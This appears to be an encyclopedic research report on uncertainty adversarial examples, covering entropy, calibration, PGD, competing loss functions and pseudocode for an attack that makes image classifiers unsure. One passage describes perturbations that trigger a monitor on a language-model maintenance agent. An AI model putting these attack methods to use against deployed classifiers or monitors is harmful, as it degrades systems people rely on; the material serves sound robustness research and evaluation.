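# Uncertainty adversarial examples: small input changes that make a classifier unsure

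## Classifier outputs, uncertainty and small perturbations

An uncertainty adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed very slightly to make a machine-learning classifier unsure what it shows. A changed photograph of a frog still shows a frog, but the classifier spreads its probability almost evenly over frog, deer, truck and every other class it can assign. Most research on adversarial examples has instead studied changes that cause wrong answers. Uncertainty also matters because many systems act on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a diagnosis network that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network cannot confidently predict whether the road is clear. Refusing to answer or referring a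 case elsewhere in this way is called rejection, and anyone who can make a classifier unsure can trigger it.

### From logits to entropy

A classifier with K classes computes K raw scores for each input. These scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, can take any real value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The resulting K numbers are positive and sum to one, and they form the output distribution. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. That probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is the most common measure of confidence.

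Predictive entropy takes all K probabilities into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of a classifier's output is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 2.30 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 6.91 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

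Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 3, 1 and 0. These give probabilities of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and an entropy of 0.52. If a change to the input moves the logits to 1.2, 1 and 0.9, the probabilities become 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, and the entropy rises to 1.09, just below the three-class maximum of 1.10. The first class still has the highest probability, so the predicted label does not change.

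Confidence and entropy usually move in opposite directions, but they measure different things. In a ten-class problem, a maximum probability of 0.5 gives an entropy of 0.69 if two classes share all the probability, or 1.79 if the other nine classes split the remaining half equally. An attack that halves the confidence may therefore leave the output far from uniform. For this reason, this report uses "underconfidence attack" as the broad term for any attack that lowers confidence or raises uncertainty, and "uncertainty adversarial example" as the narrower term.

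Neither number need match how often the classifier is right. Calibration is the name for that match: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

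$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while the much older and smaller LeNet was close to calibrated. Unlike entropy, which is computed for a single input, expected calibration error (ECE) is computed over a set of predictions. If an attacker lowered the confidence on every test image to 0.15 but left accuracy unchanged at 95%, the ECE would be 0.80.

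Uncertainty also has different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, as when a handwritten "5" looks so much like an "S" that nobody could tell which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when someone who has never studied mushrooms has to say whether one is poisonous. Both examples come from *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024), which follows the common practice of using softmax entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. In the textbook distinction, more information can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. The standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), adds that a change of context can turn one into the other. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes reducibility as a definition, because some epistemic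 uncertainty remains however much data is collected from the setting where the model is used. A successful uncertainty attack does not fit this distinction well, because it raises the entropy as though the picture were ambiguous when the picture is assumed to be clear.

### The norm ball and the search inside it

The attacker may not change the input freely. The allowed inputs form a norm ball around the original x, meaning every x′ whose distance from x is at most a budget ε:

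$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

In the most studied case the norm is $\ell_\infty$, which measures the largest change to any single number in the input. Image files store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in the image change by up to eight levels at once. This norm and budget are the running example here. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, uses the same setting for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet.

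Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step for the $\ell_\infty$ case as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\bigr)$$

Here L is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, normally the classifier's loss on the true label. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise L. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same amount α, and the projection Π moves the image back into the ball if it has left. The search starts from a random point near the original image and repeats this step. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of eight levels and steps of two levels, with seven steps during training and twenty in their hardest test. They also restarted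 the search 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a single run seldom misses a much better attack. An attacker who wants uncertainty replaces L with a different quantity and keeps the rest of the procedure, but the search may not work as well there, since their evidence covers only the ordinary classification loss.

PGD uses gradients, and computing them requires access to the model. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit queries and read the replies. Gray-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Assuming white-box access is generous to the attacker,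 but it lets researchers test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack on confidence, the attacker can see directly whether uncertainty is rising if the service returns probabilities, but not if it returns only a label.

### What makes an input an uncertainty adversarial example

An input x′ made from x is an uncertainty adversarial example when it meets three conditions:

1. It lies within the budget, so $\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$.
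2. Its output distribution is closer to uniform than the original's, so predictive entropy rises towards log K.
3. Its true label is still the true label of x.

The definition makes sense only if the perturbation preserves the true label. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, and a classifier that gave a uniform output for a grey square would be behaving well. The perturbation budget is meant to exclude such cases. Croce and colleagues say that they rely on budgets from the literature, chosen so that the true label "should stay the same" throughout the ball of allowed perturbations. Benchmarks copy the label from the unperturbed image without asking anyone to look again at the perturbed one, so whether people would still give it that label is an empirical question.

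The definition sets no minimum for the rise in entropy, so two papers that report a "successful" attack may mean very different increases in uncertainty. A misclassification attack on an image doesn't have this ambiguity, because the predicted label is either right or wrong.

The input's true label has to stay fixed, but the classifier's predicted label can change. The predicted label stayed the same in the three-class example above. When ten classes all have probabilities near 0.10, however, a difference in the third decimal place decides which class has the highest probability, and that class may well be wrong. A benchmark based only on predicted labels would record this as an ordinary misclassification, without showing what happened to the other nine probabilities.

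Ordinary misclassification attacks often lower entropy rather than raise it. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports results for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text, under three strong white-box attacks at a budget of 1/255. On most of the 16 datasets, both accuracy and entropy fell, meaning that CLIP made more errors while becoming more certain.

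### From a line in a taxonomy to working attacks

The idea is nearly as old as the deep-learning literature on adversarial examples, but for years researchers only listed it as a possible attack goal. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) ranked four such goals from least to most demanding. The first was "confidence reduction", which produces "class ambiguity", and the other three were kinds of misclassification. Their own algorithms pursued the hardest goal, making a classifier label a chosen handwritten digit as another chosen digit, and succeeded 97% of the time by altering about 4% of the input features on average. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) still listed confidence reduction but noted that it "is not explored in the adversarial example literature".

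Research on adversarial examples has used uncertainty as a defence. If adversarial inputs tend to make a model unsure, a system can reject any input the model is unsure about. One early detector caught 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A later attack got past it 98% of the time by lowering the uncertainty as well as changing the label, though it needed a large perturbation. Attackers facing such detectors always wanted the model's uncertainty to be low, which may partly explain why so little work was done on attacks that raise it.

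In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) presented ACE, an attack that changes a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. ACE lowers confidence on images the classifier gets right and raises it on images it gets wrong. They tested it on general-purpose ImageNet classifiers and described it as the first algorithm to attack only the uncertainty estimate of any model, with or without access to the model's internals.

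In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) studied only attacks that make a model overconfident, using out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike anything in the training data. They trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models rejected any prediction with confidence below 0.9. No CIFAR-10 class is correct for a house number, so the models should produce high-entropy predictions and reject them. The attack uses PGD to push each input towards the class to which the model already gives the highest probability, because that class is usually the closest.

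With a budget of 0.016, about 4/255, the attack's effect varied widely between methods. SNGP is a network whose final layer is a Gaussian process, meant to give uncertain predictions far from the training data. Its average entropy fell from 1.04 to 0.04, and its rejection rate from 90% to 2%. The rejection rate of DUE, another Gaussian-process method, fell less on the same images, from 95% to 81%. But when Zeng and colleagues trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, with a budget of 0.1, DUE's rejection rate fell from 69% to 1%, so a good result on one pair of datasets did not predict a good result on another. Adversarial training, which fits a model to inputs perturbed to maximise its loss, helped considerably: an ensemble of networks trained this way with the larger of two budgets still rejected 90% of the attacked house numbers, compared with 98% before the attack.

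In these results, an attack designed to make an ordinary ensemble more certain sometimes made it less certain. The smallest budget lowered entropy on the house numbers from 0.45 to 0.34, but the two larger budgets raised it to 0.51 and 0.68. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the best budget differing between datasets. Another possible explanation is that their attack on ensembles took a single step, and a single long step can easily overshoot the intended region of high confidence.

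### Availability and integrity

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, gave the two directions their names and put them in one formula. For an uncertainty measure U, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \gamma \cdot U(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p < \varepsilon$$

Setting γ = 1 gives an overconfidence attack, which lowers uncertainty, and γ = −1 gives an underconfidence attack, which raises it. The formula does not constrain the predicted label, and the attacker does not need to know the true label. By contrast, an attacker using ACE needs the true label to decide whether to raise or lower uncertainty for each image.

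Lowering a model's uncertainty damages integrity, because the system accepts outputs it should have flagged. Ledda and colleagues describe a tool that counts people in a crowd from surveillance video. In bad light its count may be far too low, but if an attack has narrowed the reported margin of error, police will trust the count anyway. Raising uncertainty damages availability. If an attack made every tumour outline uncertain, a doctor who checks uncertain outlines by hand would have to check them all, and the tool would save no time even if every outline were correct.

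*ConfGuard* (2026) reports a measured case from outside image classification, involving a monitor for a language-model agent that plans machine maintenance. The monitor refers a query to people when sensor readings stray too far from familiar ones. A perturbation fitted to trigger the monitor sent 96% of queries to the maintenance planners. The agent made no wrong dispatches, so the paper classes this as a failure of availability, not of decision integrity. It also notes that such an attack is easy to notice because the flood of referrals alerts the operator.

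Not everyone divides attacks this way. Papernot and colleagues had classed confidence reduction as an attack on integrity. NIST also places evasion attacks, which perturb inputs to a finished model, under integrity. It attributes availability breakdowns to corrupted training data, corrupted model parameters and queries that waste energy or time. An underconfidence attack perturbs inputs as an evasion attack does, but its effect is an availability breakdown. The classification also depends on what the system does when it is unsure. Referring cases to a person creates extra work, but a content filter that lets through whatever it cannot confidently block would fail on integrity if an attacker made it unsure. Ledda and colleagues' split works best for systems with a rejection option, which are the ones they had in mind.

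In 2023, Ledda and colleagues tested only attacks that make a model overconfident, which they chose because these violate integrity, as standard evasion attacks do. On CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, they attacked several methods that estimate uncertainty, most of which compare the outputs of many networks or of many randomised runs of one network. They then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 and perturbed the unfamiliar ones. As the budget grew, the models began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones, although rejection is meant to filter out the unfamiliar. Ensembles, widely regarded as the most dependable of these methods, were the least robust. The group left underconfidence attacks to future work, and acknowledged the following year that they had examined that case "only theoretically", without a loss function.

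Other researchers soon ran the missing experiments. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) tested underconfidence attacks, overconfidence attacks and two mixed forms, one that maximizes miscalibration and one that sets a random confidence target for each input. All four keep the predicted label fixed, so the paper's definition of an "underconfidence attack" is stricter than the one in the 2023 threat model. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacked a Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits and found that raising its entropy on digits was easier than lowering its entropy on unfamiliar letters.

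## Loss functions that pull the output toward uniform

PGD raises or lowers a single number, and an attacker who wants uncertainty can choose among several. A uniform output has the highest possible entropy, the lowest possible top probability and no gap between the top two classes, so the attacker could target any of these. The choice matters because the search is confined to a small norm ball and may end well short of uniform, at a point that depends on the loss function.

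### Four objectives

Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Let m be the class with the highest probability and n the runner-up. The attacker can then:

1. maximise the entropy, $H(p)$;
2. minimise the cross-entropy to the uniform target, $\mathrm{CE}(u,p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$;
3. minimise the maximum softmax probability, $p_m$;
4. minimise the margin between the top two classes, $p_m - p_n$.

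Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training a classifier. In training, the target puts all the probability on the correct class, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that class. With a uniform target, the loss is the average of this negative logarithm over all the classes.

Entropy, uniform cross-entropy and the maximum probability reach their best values only at the uniform output. The margin reaches its best value, zero, whenever two classes tie for the highest probability, even if the other classes have almost none. The table gives all four quantities for some outputs of a ten-class classifier, with entropy and cross-entropy in nats (natural-logarithm units).

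| Output over ten classes | Entropy | Uniform cross-entropy | Maximum probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class at 0.999, nine share the rest | 0.010 | 8.19 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Two classes tied near 0.5, the others at one in a million each | 0.69 | 11.19 | 0.500 | 0 |
| One class at 0.5, nine share the rest | 1.79 | 2.67 | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| Uniform | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.100 | 0 |

The two middle rows have the same confidence but very different entropies. An attacker who minimises the maximum probability has no reason to prefer either output, and one who minimises the margin would pick the two-way tie, which has the lower entropy. If the target system rejects inputs with entropy above 1 nat, for example, it would accept the two-way tie and reject the other output.

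In the cross-entropy column, the two-way tie is surprisingly further from the optimum (11.19) than the output of a classifier that is 99.9% sure (8.19). Entropy ranks these two outputs in the opposite order.

### Two directions of one divergence

The disagreement comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{r_k}$$

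The divergence is zero when q and r are equal and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, so swapping q and r generally changes the answer. Putting the classifier's output first gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_k p_k \log p_k - \sum_k p_k \log\tfrac{1}{K} = \log K - H(p)$$

because the probabilities sum to one. Log K is a constant, so maximising the entropy and minimising KL(p‖u) are the same objective. Putting the uniform distribution first gives

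$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = \sum_k \tfrac{1}{K}\log\tfrac{1}{K} - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k = \mathrm{CE}(u,p) - \log K$$

so minimising uniform cross-entropy is the same as minimising KL(u‖p), and that is a different objective.

KL(p‖u) and KL(u‖p) differ in how they treat classes with almost no probability. KL(p‖u) weights each class's logarithm by $p_k$, so a class with probability one in a million contributes almost nothing. KL(u‖p) weights every class by 1/K, so a class's term grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Suppose nine of ten classes have probability of about 1/9 each and the tenth has one in a trillion. The entropy is 2.20 nats, 95% of the maximum, and KL(p‖u) is only 0.11, but KL(u‖p) is 2.44 because of the tenth class. An attacker minimising KL(u‖p) would still focus on raising that class's probability, although raising it to 0.1 would add only 0.11 nats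 of entropy.

Both divergences are also used in training to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) rewarded entropy directly, a method they call the confidence penalty. They noted that reversing the divergence gives label smoothing, an older method that mixes a little uniform probability into the training target. In *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) placed the two at opposite ends of a continuous family of divergences. They proved that KL(u‖p) is the only member of the family that can become infinite, which happens exactly when some class has zero probability.

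They also trained translation models with both penalties. On one German-to-English dataset, the best label-smoothing model and the best confidence-penalty model translated about equally well, with BLEU scores of 37.2 and 37.5, but their average entropies were 0.40 and 0.81 of the maximum. The penalties had different strengths, so this is not a clean comparison. It does show that two objectives with the same optimum can produce quite different outputs when something keeps the model from reaching that optimum, as the correct answers do in training and the norm ball does in an attack.

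### What each loss does to the logits

PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. By the chain rule, this is the gradient with respect to the logits, backpropagated through the network. The network is the same for every loss, so the losses differ only in their logit gradients.

The softmax function has the derivative $\partial p_k/\partial z_j = p_k(\mathbb{1}[k=j] - p_j)$, where the bracket equals one if k and j are the same class and zero otherwise. For the entropy this gives

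$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -\sum_k (\log p_k + 1)\,\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_j} = -p_j(\log p_j + 1) + p_j\sum_k p_k(\log p_k + 1)$$

The last sum equals 1 − H, and the expression simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -p_j\,(\log p_j + H)$$

Pereyra and colleagues describe this as a weighted deviation from the mean. The quantity −log p_j measures how surprising class j would be, and H is the average surprise. Raising the logit of any class with above-average surprise raises the entropy.

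For uniform cross-entropy it helps to write the loss in logits first. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_i e^{z_i}$,

$$\mathrm{CE}(u,p) = \log\sum_i e^{z_i} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}(u,p)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \frac{1}{K}$$

An attacker who minimises this loss raises the logit of every class with probability below 1/K and lowers the logit of every class above it. An attacker who maximises the entropy $H$ does the same with a threshold of $e^{-H}$, which is at least 1/K and much higher when the classifier is confident. If a class's probability lies between the two thresholds, the first attacker lowers its logit and the second raises it.

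The other two gradients follow from the same softmax derivative. For the maximum probability, the gradient is $p_m(1-p_m)$ on the top logit and $-p_m p_j$ on each of the others. For the margin $d = p_m - p_n$, it is $p_m(1-d)$ on the top logit, $-p_n(1+d)$ on the runner-up and $-p_j d$ on each of the rest.

When a ten-class classifier puts 0.999 on the top class and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy of its output is 0.010. The entropy gradient on the top logit is then −0.999 × (−0.001 + 0.010), about 0.009 in size. For uniform cross-entropy it is 0.999 − 0.1, or 0.899, roughly a hundred times larger. The usual form of PGD still takes exactly the same step for both losses, because the two gradients differ only in overall size, which the sign function discards. Both attacks push the top logit down and the nine others up by equal amounts. Minimising the maximum probability also gives this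 step.

The directions differ once the classes below the top one have unequal probabilities. Suppose the top class has probability 0.87, the runner-up has 0.12, and the other eight share the last 0.01. The table shows the direction in which each attack pushes the logits, scaled so that the push on the top logit is always −1.

| Objective | Top logit | Runner-up | Other eight together |
|---|---|---|---|
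| Maximise entropy | −1 | +0.76 | +0.24 |
| Minimise uniform cross-entropy | −1 | −0.03 | +1.03 |
| Minimise maximum probability | −1 | +0.92 | +0.08 |
| Minimise margin | −1 | +0.97 | +0.03 |

Three of the attacks mostly raise the runner-up's logit. Uniform cross-entropy lowers it slightly, because the runner-up's probability of 0.12 is already above the uniform value of 0.1, and raises only the logits of the eight unlikely classes. As a result, two attacks can change the same pixel in opposite directions. If brightening a pixel raised the runner-up's logit by some amount and lowered each of the eight others by the same amount, the entropy attack would brighten it and the cross-entropy attack would darken it.

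Whether it works better to raise the runner-up or the eight unlikely classes depends on the perturbation budget. If the budget is too small to raise the unlikely classes meaningfully, a near-tie between the top two classes may be the most uncertain output the attack can reach. With a larger budget, some attacks can get stuck at that tie. Minimising the margin makes no further progress because the margin is already zero. Minimising the maximum probability lowers the top class and mostly raises its rival, so successive steps can swap the two back and forth. The gradients of entropy and uniform cross-entropy still point away from an exact tie and towards the unlikely classes, though the entropy gradient there is weak.

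Uniform cross-entropy also has the advantage of being convex in the logits. For a linear classifier, minimising it over the norm ball is therefore a convex problem, so every local minimum is global. Entropy lacks this property because it flattens out where the classifier is very confident. In a deep network, the logits are not linear in the input, so neither loss guarantees that an attack will find the global optimum.

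### When a small gradient becomes zero

Taking the sign of a gradient makes its size irrelevant, unless the gradient is exactly zero. This can happen because computers store numbers with limited precision, so a probability that is too small rounds to zero (underflow). *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that $e^{-\lambda}$, where λ is the gap between the top logit and another, becomes zero once λ exceeds about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit. In the example with 0.999 on the top class, the gap is 9.1, so in 16-bit arithmetic a gap less than twice as large would round the other classes' probabilities to zero. The gradients of the entropy, the maximum probability and the margin would then all be zero, as would their signs, and the image would not change.

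This problem has misled evaluations of ordinary misclassification attacks, whose loss also flattens out when a classifier is confidently right. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) observed that multiplying a classifier's logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged but can stop PGD completely. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) showed the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. With a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, the gradient was zero for almost every colour value, so PGD was ineffective and the model looked robust. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the attack much more effective.

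Uniform cross-entropy avoids the problem because its gradient with respect to the logits doesn't vanish. Even if the top probability rounds to one and the others to zero, the gradient is 1 − 1/K on the top logit and −1/K on each of the others. An attacker who prefers to maximize entropy can divide the logits by a constant. This changes the entropy's value, but the uniform output remains the optimum because equal logits stay equal after division. For the margin, the simplest fix is to use the difference in logits, $z_m - z_n$, whose gradient has constant size.

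The size of the gradient also matters in attacks that don't take its sign. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* multiplies the raw gradient by a fixed learning rate at each step. With this kind of update, a loss whose gradient is a hundred times larger moves the image a hundred times as far, unless the attacker adjusts the learning rate.

### The attack loop

The attack takes a few lines of code with uniform cross-entropy as the loss. Here the colour values run from 0 to 1, and `z(x)` returns the logits.

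```
input: image x, classifier z, budget eps, step size a, steps T

x_adv  = clip(x + random noise in [-eps, eps], 0, 1)
best   = x
best_H = entropy(softmax(z(x)))

repeat T times:
    s     = z(x_adv)
    L     = logsumexp(s) - mean(s)        # CE(u, p)
    g     = gradient of L with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv - a * sign(g)           # MINUS: descend on L
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps) # back into the norm ball
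    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)             # back to valid colours
    h     = entropy(softmax(z(x_adv)))
    if h > best_H:
        best, best_H = x_adv, h

return best
```

The minus sign is the main difference from the PGD step in the previous section. That step increases the loss on the true label, while this one decreases the loss because it measures distance from the target. To maximise entropy instead, the attacker replaces L with the entropy and changes the minus to a plus. The wrong sign produces an overconfidence attack, and published formulas are not always reliable on this point. The update in *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) adds the signed gradient of the cross-entropy against a uniform target, which taken literally would push the output away from uniform. Ledda and colleagues swap the maximum and minimum in their general definition of the two attack directions, though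 the specific losses that follow are correct.

The loop returns the highest-entropy image it has produced, which may not be the last one. Steps of a fixed size can overshoot, and a step that lowers the cross-entropy can also lower the entropy, since the two measures rank outputs differently. If the attacker knows the entropy threshold at which the system rejects an input, the loop can stop as soon as the entropy passes it. Pereyra and colleagues tried a training penalty that likewise applies only while entropy is below a chosen level.

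### Which attacks use which loss

Published attacks cover all four objectives, but the papers seldom explain the choice. Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE lowers confidence by minimising the probability of the predicted class, while a constraint keeps that class the most probable. Without the constraint, an attacker could keep lowering that probability after another class had overtaken it, and might end with a confident wrong answer. Obadinma also keeps the predicted label fixed, but minimises the margin.

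Hong and colleagues use uniform cross-entropy as the loss in their slowdown attack, which targets networks that stop computing early when they are confident. Ledda and colleagues use the same loss in their 2024 experiments. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* minimises KL(u‖p) in one attack and the squared distance between the average prediction and the uniform distribution in another. *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (2020) maximises entropy directly over the input, as an extra term in the search for perturbations, but does so to make harder training images rather than to attack a classifier.

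In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared the margin loss with KL(p‖u), the entropy objective. They attacked graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The attacker adds or removes links at the target node and must leave its predicted label unchanged. They tested both losses on models they had first calibrated by nine methods, and scored each attack by the calibration error (ECE) it caused.

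Attacks using KL(p‖u) produced a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than attacks using the margin loss in 25 of the 27 combinations of nine calibration methods and three citation datasets. Averaged over the nine methods, the ECE after the attack was 0.070 with KL(p‖u) and 0.052 with the margin loss on CiteSeer, 0.068 and 0.046 on Cora, and 0.047 and 0.040 on CoraML. The difference varied widely between methods. On Cora, replacing the margin loss with KL(p‖u) nearly doubled the ECE for one method, from 0.054 to 0.104, but barely changed it for another, from 0.0277 to 0.0282.

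Dang and colleagues argue that the margin loss fails to push outputs towards uniform and too easily flips the label, which ends the attack. That fits the gradients above, since nearly all of the margin loss's upward push goes to the runner-up. Their explanation of why KL(p‖u) does better is less convincing. They say a low-probability class has little influence because its coefficient in the gradient is small. But that coefficient is $\log(K p_k) + 1$, which is −5.9 for a probability of 0.0001 in a ten-class problem, so its magnitude is not small. A simpler explanation is that KL(p‖u) gives the top two classes almost the same coefficient when their probabilities are close. Swapping them then does little to reduce the loss, and moving probability to the classes below reduces it more.

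The result probably carries over to images in part. The graph attack picks the link with the largest estimated effect, so, as in sign-based PGD, the comparison depends on the gradient's direction and not its overall size. But changing a link is much coarser than changing a pixel by a few levels, which makes accidental label flips more likely and may exaggerate the margin's weakness. ECE also depends only on the top probability, so it doesn't measure how evenly the rest is spread. The search procedure can also matter more than the loss. On PubMed, another citation dataset, with temperature scaling for calibration, the error rose from 0.074 to 0.135. The paper attributes this increase to beam search, which keeps several candidate graphs at each step instead of one.

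Nobody seems to have published the equivalent comparison between entropy and uniform cross-entropy on images, with the same model, budget and number of steps. This gap affects how to interpret robustness results. Ledda and colleagues ran 150 steps of PGD on uniform cross-entropy, checked that the loss had converged, and reported the predictive entropy on the resulting images as the upper end of what an attacker could reach. Convergence on uniform cross-entropy doesn't guarantee maximum entropy, so the true upper end may be higher. An evaluator could easily reduce the risk of underestimating it by running the attack with both losses and keeping the higher-entropy result for each image.

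## How this differs from causing a wrong answer

When a classifier is confidently right about an input, misclassification and uncertainty attacks both start by lowering the probability of the correct class, so at first they often change the input in nearly the same way. They start to differ near the decision boundary, where the top two classes have equal probability. A two-class linear classifier is simple enough to show this exactly.

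### A linear classifier with two classes

The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. This gives a single logit z, which determines the probability p of the first class:

$$z(x) = w\cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the first class is the true label and the logit is 4. The classifier is then right with a confidence of 0.98, and its entropy is 0.09 nats. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ changes the logit by w·δ. If each value can move by at most ε, the logit falls furthest when every value moves the full distance against the sign of its weight:

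$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = -\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = -\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Suppose the absolute weights add up to 100. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the average absolute weight is about 0.03. With a budget of 8/255, the logit can fall by at most 100 × 8/255, or 3.14, from 4 to 0.86. The classifier is still right, but its confidence falls to 0.70 and its entropy rises to 0.61 nats, 88% of the two-class maximum of 0.69.

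A misclassification test records no failure here. It could even certify the image as robust, because the lowest logit anywhere in the norm ball is 0.86, which is still positive. But a system that rejects predictions with confidence below 0.9 would reject this image. The attacker needs a budget of only about 4.6 colour levels to trigger that rejection, compared with 10.2 to change the label.

The next table shows what happens as the budget grows. The middle columns describe an attacker who always pushes the logit as low as possible, and the last column gives the highest entropy any attacker could reach.

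| Budget in colour levels | Logit | Predicted label | Confidence | Entropy | Highest reachable entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | right | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2.43 | right | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.86 | right | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 12 | −0.71 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 16 | −2.27 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The two attacks are identical up to 10.2 levels. Beyond that, the misclassification attacker keeps lowering the logit, making the classifier more confident in the wrong class, while the uncertainty attacker stops at a logit of zero. With a limit of 16 levels, the misclassification attacker leaves the classifier about 91% sure of the wrong class, and the uncertainty attacker leaves it at 50%.

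The success of an uncertainty attack is therefore a matter of degree. Any cut-off has to be set separately, usually by the threshold at which a particular system rejects an input or refers it for help. The attacker also doesn't need the true label, because moving the logit towards zero raises the entropy whether the logit starts positive or negative. If the logit had started at −4, the classifier would already have been wrong and a misclassification attacker would have had nothing to do. An uncertainty attacker could still raise the entropy, though making a wrong answer less confident may help the system's users.

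### More than two classes

With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, but this isn't true with more classes. When two classes tie for first place, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so the entropy is at least log 2, or 0.69 nats. That minimum is only 30% of the maximum entropy for ten classes and 10% for a thousand. With ten classes, an image can therefore cross from "frog" to "deer" without its entropy rising above 30% of the maximum, and end up classified as "deer" with high confidence.

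The reverse can also happen. In the earlier three-class example, the entropy rose almost to its maximum but the predicted label stayed the same.

A misclassification attack usually maximizes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, which favors confident wrong answers over nearly uniform outputs. With ten classes, a uniform output scores 2.30, while an output with 0.999 on a wrong class and the rest spread evenly scores 9.1. An attack allowed large enough input changes will therefore move past the uncertain region and should produce confident errors. Attacks that stop at the decision boundary should produce low-confidence errors.

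In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attacks on classifiers for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Most of the resulting wrong predictions had low entropy, and attacks that reached a higher loss tended to leave lower entropy. The exceptions came from weaker attacks such as DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary and so leaves the image just beyond it.

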